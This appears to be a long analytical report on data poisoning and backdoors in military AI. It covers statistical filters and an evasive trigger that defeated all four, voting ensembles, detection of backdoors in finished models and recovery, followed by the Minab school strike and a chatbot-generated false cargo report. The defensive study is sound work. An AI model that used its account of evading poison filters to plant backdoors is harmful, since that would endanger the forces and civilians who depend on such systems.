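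For web data, the joint guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That is weak protection against an operation like the Pravda network, which repeats the same articles across about 150 domains. Engineers would have to count owners instead of domains, and the owners have good reason to hide their identities. The agencies also recommend removing near-duplicates, which would help because 150 copies of an article would then count as one, unless the network reworded each copy.

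### Statistical filters

Poisoned items that pass every individual check may still stand out as a group. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposes looking for them inside a trained model. Engineers first train a model on the suspect data. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which it uses to predict the label. A model with a backdoor has to react strongly to the trigger, because little else separates a launcher labelled "lorry" from ordinary launchers. The representations of poisoned images therefore tend to lie to one side of those of clean images with the same label.

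For each label, a program finds the average representation $\bar R$ and the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. It then gives every image $x_i$ a score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The engineers remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. A model trained on data that included 250 poisoned images misclassified more than 90 percent of the pictures that carried the trigger. The model retrained after filtering misclassified them about as often as a model trained without poisoned images.

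The method has two drawbacks. Engineers must guess the largest amount of poison that might be present, and the filter then removes one and a half times that amount under every label, whether or not any poison is there. It also works less well when poison is rare. Tran and colleagues proved that filtering succeeds if the average poisoned and average clean representations are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

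Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison under the label and $\sigma$ is the largest spread of either group in any direction. To guarantee that the filter works, the groups' averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5 percent poison and about $77\sigma$ apart at 0.1 percent. The filter may also succeed with smaller gaps, but without that guarantee.

Activation clustering splits the same representations into two groups for each label and removes one group if it looks like poison. Two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, refine these ideas. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested all four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. They used an ordinary patch as the trigger, then a version designed to make the model represent poisoned and clean images alike.

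| Filter | Ordinary patch: poison removed (percent) | Ordinary patch: clean images lost (percent) | Evasive patch: poison removed (percent) | Evasive patch: attack success rate after filtering and retraining (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 100 | 7.1 | 0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 3.5 | 0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 94.8 |

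The same design evaded all four filters, so a force would have gained little protection by keeping secret which one it used. The evasive version of a second attack was less effective than the ordinary version, succeeding 76.5 percent of the time before any filtering, compared with 89 percent. Both evasive attacks were also easier to detect when the researchers planted 1,000 images instead of 150.

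*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already reported poor results from spectral signatures, a method for filtering out poisoned data. In a set of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the filter could flag 135, and the researchers even specified which category it should search. In most of their tests it found no poisoned images, whereas picking 135 at random would have found about 17.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy helps show which kinds of poisoning a given check can miss. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) matches five of the taxonomy's entries to data poisoning. Two of the five are "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned item carries a correct label, so a reviewer who looks for wrong labels finds nothing. NIST separately lists model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, so no check of the training data can reveal it. Kiribuchi and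 colleagues find the taxonomy repetitive because it sorts attacks by type of AI system and by the attacker's aim, so one method can appear several times. The method usually matters more than the aim when choosing a check.

Hershkovitz warns that clean-label poison looks statistically normal, and that many leading detectors do little better than chance when poison makes up less than 1 percent of the data. Results from Qi and colleagues suggest this warning is too sweeping. Their poison made up only about 0.3 percent of the images, yet the SPECTRE filter removed at least 96 percent of it in each of the six older attacks they tried, and all of it in the clean-label attack. But the filters they tested failed when the attacker knew the idea behind them.

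### What false alarms cost

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a training set has 10 million items, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99 percent of the poison but also flags 1 percent of the clean items. It flags about 248 poisoned items and about 100,000 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged item is poisoned is

$$\frac{248}{248 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.25\ \text{percent}$$

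or about one in 400. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 835 hours to look through them all.

When preparing training data, engineers can discard everything the filter flags without reviewing it. This removes 1 percent of the data and leaves two or three poisoned items. In the language-model experiment in which 250 poisoned documents worked, 100 failed, so two or three would probably have no effect. The main danger is that the filter also flags clean items that are unusual. If the force has only 200 pictures of a new launcher, the filter may remove many of them. People should review the flagged pictures of rare equipment and let the software discard the other flagged items.

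Discarding flagged pages is much riskier in live intelligence. Maven takes in about six million pages of text a day, so the same error rate would flag 60,000 clean pages daily. One of them might be the only true report that the launchers have left the yard. A first report of something new is more likely to be flagged than a routine report because it is unusual. Checking all 60,000 pages instead of discarding them would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts, at two minutes a page.

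A force could instead keep every page and show the warning only when a search retrieves a flagged one. If the software gives the language model five pages per question, and 1 percent of clean pages are flagged, about one question in twenty would trigger a warning. An analyst could follow up on that many, for example by asking for another satellite pass.

### Training that limits each item's influence

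Engineers can also assume that some poison will get through, and train the model so that it does less damage. A simple method is to change how training penalises errors. A model that estimates a number, such as the distance to a target, normally pays a penalty of half the squared error, so one absurd item can pull it a long way. The Huber loss, which Hershkovitz lists among the cheap defences, grows more slowly once the error $a$ exceeds a limit $\delta$:

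$$L_\delta(a)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 a^2 & \text{if } |a|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\left(|a|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{if } |a|>\delta\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, an item that is wrong by 10 adds 9.5 to the total penalty instead of 50. This helps against extreme values, but clean-label poison can work without producing any.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also suggest diluting a small amount of poison with clean data. That advice may not work against backdoors in language models, since extra clean text did little to protect them in the study of 250 documents.

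*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense that provably limits the effect of poisoned data. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote. A fixed calculation on each item decides which part it joins, so an inserted item can reach only one model and change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models look at a picture, and 70 vote "launcher", 20 vote "lorry" and 10 vote for something else. In the worst case, each poisoned item moves one vote from "launcher" to "lorry". After 24 items the vote is 46 to 44, and "launcher" still wins. After 25 it is 45 to 45. In general, if $n_1$ models choose the winner and $n_2$ the runner-up, the result is safe against

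$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted items, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. The guarantee is therefore 24 items, or 25 if a tie would go to "launcher". Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the altered version may join a different part.

That is far short of 250. Even if all 100 models agreed, the guarantee would cover at most 50 items. If votes split in the same 70-to-20 proportion, a force would need about 1,000 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data, to withstand 250 items. Levine and Feizi measured how accuracy falls as each model's share of the data gets smaller. The table's last column gives the number of inserted or deleted items at which at least half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

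| Task and number of training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote (percent) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 |
| German road signs, 39,209 | 50 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German road signs, 39,209 | 100 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50,000 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50,000 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 |
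| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5 | None |

On the photographs, a single model is right about 92 percent of the time, so even using 50 models gives up a lot of accuracy to protect against nine items. Only the digits, which are very easy to read, allow a guarantee against more than 250 items. Finding vehicles in satellite images is surely closer to the harder tasks, although a force with millions of pictures could train each model on far more data.

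The method works better if the force trusts its pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures, and only the labels are split among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version kept 89 percent accuracy on the photographs and withstood 392 changed labels. This version suits an agency that owns its imagery but pays a company to label it, as NGA does. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) measures how such groups of models hold up in the worst case, using knowledge of the models' inner workings that earlier work had not used.

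*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger could not have fooled the models without any poisoning. A much stronger guarantee is unlikely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible, though this depends on a conjecture that is unproved in general.

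In practice, voting may protect a model much better than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that one bad item is enough to capture a model, but capturing the language models in the 250-document study took more than 100. An attacker would have to capture about 25 of the 100 models. At 250 items each, that would take about 6,250 items if the attacker could choose which model received each one, or about 25,000 if the items spread evenly over all the models.

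An experiment with language models suggests the same thing. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), researchers manipulated 10 percent of the preference data, the human judgements used to fine-tune a model. In one test the attack succeeded 35.7 percent of the time against a single model and 1.49 percent of the time against a vote of 20 models. No guarantee for 20 models covers this much manipulated data, and an attack designed to defeat voting might succeed more often than the existing one the researchers used.

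Armed forces could also split the data by supplier. With 20 suppliers and a model for each, a vote of 14 to 4 would withstand four dishonest suppliers, however many pictures each had poisoned. They would need reliable records of which supplier each picture came from, and suppliers who had copied the same website would not be independent. Each model would also be trained on only one supplier's pictures, which would probably make it less accurate.

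### Testing the finished model

Test pictures held back from a poisoned dataset may carry the same false labels as the rest, so a poisoned model can still score well on them. Engineers need a separate test set they have collected and labelled themselves. They should also report results for each type of object, since a model can have good overall accuracy and still get every picture of one type of radar wrong.

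If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 test pictures, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 on similar pictures. That estimate does not apply to pictures of a launcher carrying an unknown backdoor trigger, which is why IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors directly in finished models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast but performs much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the answer, searching for a small change that repeatedly makes the model give the same wrong label. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing power.

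Both methods can raise false alarms, because models trained on unpoisoned data also learn misleading associations. A model whose training pictures show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this for a backdoor. The same can happen with military data if, say, most pictures of a certain launcher show it in snow. Such a false alarm may still be useful, since an enemy can exploit an accidental weakness as well as a planted one.

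The best detectors also depended on reliable backdoors. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in one set of language models, whose backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst were roughly equal to random guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models.

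However, an unreliable backdoor is less useful for hiding a single launcher. If it works 30 percent of the time and the results are independent, it hides the launcher on three satellite passes in a row less than 3 percent of the time. It would be more useful to an enemy who wanted to hide some of a hundred launchers and did not care which ones.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible text triggers for the older detection methods to be practical. Their list of future work includes models above seven billion parameters. The commercial models the Pentagon is putting on classified networks are almost certainly much larger than that.

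Once a model is in use, engineers can watch for changes in its performance. The joint guidance suggests that slow decline usually means the world has changed since training, while a sudden drop is more likely to come from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but the gradual distortions that Conti recommends using against America's rivals would look like the effect of a changing world.

### Going back to a clean version

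If engineers find poison among the documents a language model retrieves, they can delete it so that the next answer no longer draws on it. Removing the effect of poisoned training data from a model is much harder. Engineers can prune the parts of the model that seem to contain a backdoor, or try "unlearning", which adjusts the model to cancel the influence of particular items. Hershkovitz writes that unlearning often fails to remove everything, and Reese and colleagues found that defenders could not be sure a repaired model was clean. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy.

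Retraining takes time, so a force also needs an older model to use in the meantime, which it can choose using provenance records. Suppose investigators learn in October that a supplier has been sending poisoned pictures, and the records show that its first delivery was in March. The force can return to February's model at once, then retrain it on everything that arrived later from other suppliers. Without the records, nobody would know whether February's model was clean. The older model will miss whatever the enemy has changed since February, such as new paint schemes, so commanders may have to choose between an outdated detector and one that may be poisoned.

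### Whether layers are enough

Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. He proposes four: keep bad data out, train models to resist it, monitor for what gets through, and prepare to repair the damage. He adds that an insider with enough privileges can bypass all four. The joint guidance describes filtering web-scale data, which is part of the first layer, as "a best-effort endeavor".

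Supporters of layered defence can reply that it only has to make poisoning too costly. If an attack needs $n$ poisoned items in the training set, and each layer $i$ lets through a share $s_i$ of them, the attacker must submit

$$N = \frac{n}{s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_k}$$

items. With $n = 250$, a source check that stops half and a filter that stops 90 percent of the rest, $N$ is 5,000. A larger attack is also easier to notice. The evasive attacks that Qi and colleagues designed began to lose their cover at 1,000 images, so a layer that forces an attacker to plant more poison also helps the next layer to find it.

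The calculation assumes that each layer catches a fixed share of the poison, but an attacker who understands the layers can change those shares. Based on figures from Qi and colleagues, all four filters together would have removed at most about 10 percent of the evasive patch images, so an attacker who needed 150 to survive would have had to plant about 167. Four filters that rely on the same idea are hardly better than one, and a force gets more from combining checks that fail for different reasons, such as a record of origin, a radar return and a vote among models trained on different suppliers' data.

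Even 5,000 text items is a small number for a state to produce. The Pravda network has published millions of articles, so developers would do better to exclude its domains than to judge its articles one by one. New domains would get through until someone identified them. Training images for a military detector are easier to protect. An enemy may be able to generate 5,000 convincing images, but it would still have to get them into deliveries from a supplier the force knows and can question.

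## What has gone wrong so far: missing data and false data

People who want these systems more connected worry mainly that a system will lack a fact somebody already knows, while those who want them closed worry mainly that it will accept something false. Two American failures in 2026 give some evidence on both. US missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, after staff relied on a target record that was years out of date. In the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had got the ship's cargo wrong. Nobody has reported evidence of poisoning in either case, so the cases are better evidence of the damage bad data can do than of how often enemies plant it.

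### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The reporters interviewed unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and put the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Figures reported in March were higher. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian officials claimed 168 to 180 deaths, which nobody had independently confirmed at the time, and ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers.

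The school stood on land once belonging to a military compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But the American record still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One US analyst reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool that did not connect to the main target database.

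That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff to enter updates by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

The uncorrected entry then went into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven did in minutes much of the list-building that used to take staff hours. Commanders can ask for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command did so. Hegseth's cuts had reduced the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams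 reviewed the site, though such a review might not have caught the mistake either.

### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed the analysts who built the target lists. These sources said the compound had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti added that an internet search could have revealed the school and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

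The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also blamed outdated intelligence, but they said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why they expected this. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake.

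These accounts are compatible. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and neither account attributes the misidentification of the building to Maven. But staff who believe that software checks the records have less reason to check them. Palantir's reply does not settle this, because a product can work as specified while its users misunderstand what it checks. According to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and the function has already caught some anomalies. Part of the check that Central Command's staff expected was therefore possible.

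### What officials have admitted

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, unnamed sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A House bill would give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of its completion, but that period will not start while the Pentagon says the report is unfinished.

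As of September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. ARY News wrote that the Pentagon had done so, but it was relaying a New York Times account of preliminary findings. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In June Trump said "Mistakes are made", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

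In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that day. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

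### Which connection was missing

If the 2019 note existed as reported, Minab is strong evidence for linking the military's own databases. The note came from an American analyst, so linking the databases would not have given outsiders access. Supporters of closure could agree to such links without giving up anything they care about.

The case for outside data is weaker, because the United States already had enough information to correct the entry, though outside data would have given it another chance to do so. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. If such a check had flagged 5 percent of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day, ten analysts could have divided up the 50 sites, spent an hour on each, and finished in five hours. An enemy could mark a launcher site as a school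 on the map, but this would not protect the launcher, because the flag would only prompt a person to look.

A link might not have been enough, since staff had repeatedly looked at the building without changing its entry. Somebody has to be responsible for acting on a note once it arrives. A humanitarian channel would also have worked only if someone had filed the school's coordinates before the war and Central Command had checked them.

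### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes a report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command produced with a chatbot in the spring of 2026. The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The table follows the sequence in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and adds, for each step, a check that could have caught the error.

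| Step | What happened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest | Read the intelligence directly |
| Answer | The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo | Trace the conclusion to a source |
| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format | Label the finding as a chatbot's |
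| Circulation | Military officials treated it as ordinary intelligence | Have a second analyst repeat the work |
| Preparation | Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off | Examine the intelligence behind the report |

At the last of these steps, shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

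The whole account rests on four unnamed people. Two of them described the armed personnel preparing to board, according to Schuler, although Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes that detail to all four. One person called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The chatbot probably had some official connection to government databases, since it drew on intercepts stored in them. Homeland Security News Wire says analysts believed the components were going to Iran, but CNN did not say where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

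CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. In Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, experienced intelligence officials complain that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools too readily. Different parts of the government use different systems, and officials told CNN there was no single standard for verifying their output.

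Access controls would probably not have stopped the report, because nothing in CNN's account suggests that the analyst lacked permission to use the data. Biba's rule, under which a conclusion is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input, would have helped more, because it would have rated the report no higher than the open-source text the chatbot used. Instead, the report's standard format made the conclusion look as reliable as any other intelligence report.

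It is not known whether the mistake came from the open sources, though supporters of closure could blame them. The chatbot may have misread an intercept or invented the cargo, and disconnecting it from the web would not have prevented either error.

The episode is still a warning about attackers, because a planted cargo listing could have passed through the same steps. It might also have survived the final check, because officials looking for a source would have found the enemy's planted document, whereas they find nothing to support a cargo that a chatbot invented.

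### Comparing the two dangers

Missing data did far more harm than false data in these two cases, since the strike on the school killed more than 150 people and the ship sailed on. That favours the supporters of connection, but two cases are too few to show which problem is worse in general. A clash with China could have killed many more people than the strike on Minab. Public cases are also unrepresentative, because a missile strike on a school is hard to conceal, whereas a false report that officials catch in time usually stays within the military.

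Missing data and false data can also overlap. The Minab entry falsely described a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it stayed false because a correction was missing. To prevent similar errors, a force has to let more people correct its records. Any of them could enter a false correction, so the force also needs a quick way to check corrections. It should review recent imagery before reclassifying a target as a protected site or a protected site as a target.

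### Why the absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence

The public warnings about poisoning are not based on a confirmed attack on a military AI intelligence system. None of Hershkovitz's four representative cases is such an attack, and DARPA cites research to justify its SABER programme. Sceptics can fairly say that the danger is unproven in practice, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear of a real attack.

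Let $p$ be the probability that someone has poisoned such a system, as judged before looking for public cases, and $r$ the probability that a real case would by now be publicly confirmed. If there is no confirmation, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{no confirmation}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{1-p\,r}$$

For the public to learn of an attack, staff must notice that something is wrong, trace it to poisoning, and have their finding published. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that an attack becomes public, $r$, is one in eight. A person who initially put the chance that an attack had happened at 20 percent, and who has heard of none, should then lower that estimate only to about 18 percent. If nine in ten attacks became public, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent.

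One chance in eight may even be an overestimate, because a detector that misses launchers due to poisoning looks much like one that misses them due to snow. Investigators need logs to tell the difference, and the early NGC2 prototype had none. The US military also told Airwars that it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select a particular strike. In its account of the ship, CNN did not say whether anyone had checked the open-source material for planted text.

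Secrecy further lowers the chance that a poisoning will become public. A force that admits its model was poisoned tells the attacker that the attack worked. The attacker has no reason to announce it either, because the victim would then retrain the model. The Pentagon has held back its report on Minab even though the strike left wreckage and more than 150 dead and led to a UN inquiry. A corrupted training set would be easier to keep secret. Leaks do happen, as the ship case shows, but that error had already put aircraft in the air.

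The lack of reports is not evidence that poisoning has happened, either. Any estimate of $p$ has to be based on how easy the attacks are and who would want to carry them out.

### What a successful attack could do between states

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on military AI and critical infrastructure could affect relations between rival powers. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned the study. It starts from the premise that researchers have written mostly about the benefits of AI that works, so proposals for governing military AI rarely deal with sabotage. It considers credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and recommends measures to make attacks less likely and less damaging. The examples below are grouped under those four headings and draw on the systems and cases already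 described.

A threat to destroy an enemy's launchers deters the enemy only if it expects the launchers to be found. An enemy that has poisoned the detector may take risks it would otherwise avoid, while the victim still believes its threat is working. The same could happen if the enemy wrongly believes the poisoning succeeded.

A false report can lead to escalation when there is little time to check it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI outside nuclear weapon systems may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. These warnings concern AI in ordinary use, but an attacker could exploit both effects. If a third country had planted the claim about the Chinese ship, it might have drawn the United States and China into a clash that neither wanted.

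The victim would find it hard to identify the attacker even after ruling out a malfunction. The poisoned data may have entered a public dataset years earlier, through a domain that someone bought under a false name. The victim might punish the wrong state, or do nothing because it could not prove who was responsible.

Poisoning could also damage trust between allies. Suppose one NATO member learns that an enemy has poisoned its vehicle detector. The other members must decide whether to ignore all the detector's reports, including the true ones, until that member has retrained the model. If they ignore them all, the attacker has deprived them of good data as well as supplying bad data. Conti proposes causing a similar loss of confidence in rivals' targeting software.

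These effects remain predictions, but the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* gives one reason to take them seriously. It argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training one. A weaker state could therefore find such an attack attractive even if it could not build a comparable system. The paper also warns that making a system more resilient often reduces its performance and may expose other weaknesses.

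### Civilians who depend on the same data

Homeland Security News Wire argues that when an armed force poisons an opponent's data, it can cause economic losses and harm civilians even if it means only to fool a targeting system. This can happen because military systems increasingly mix their own intelligence with commercial and public data.

Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build software for tracking American naval forces from public information. The software collected data including the transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft. The US Navy could be tempted to defeat such software by filling the public feeds with false positions, but merchant crews use the same transponder broadcasts to avoid collisions. A false warship that misled Iranian software could also make a tanker change course in a crowded strait.

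Public maps carry a similar risk. If Iran marked dozens of launcher sites as schools, ambulance drivers and parents would see the false entries too. American officers who had rejected many of these entries might then be quicker to reject a real school, like the one in Minab.

The argument applies most strongly to feeds, maps and datasets that civilians also use, because the attacker cannot choose who will read the false data. It does not rule out all deception. A wooden decoy launcher mainly misleads people looking for launchers, and a warship that switches off its transponder does not falsify anyone else's position, though nearby ships lose a warning.
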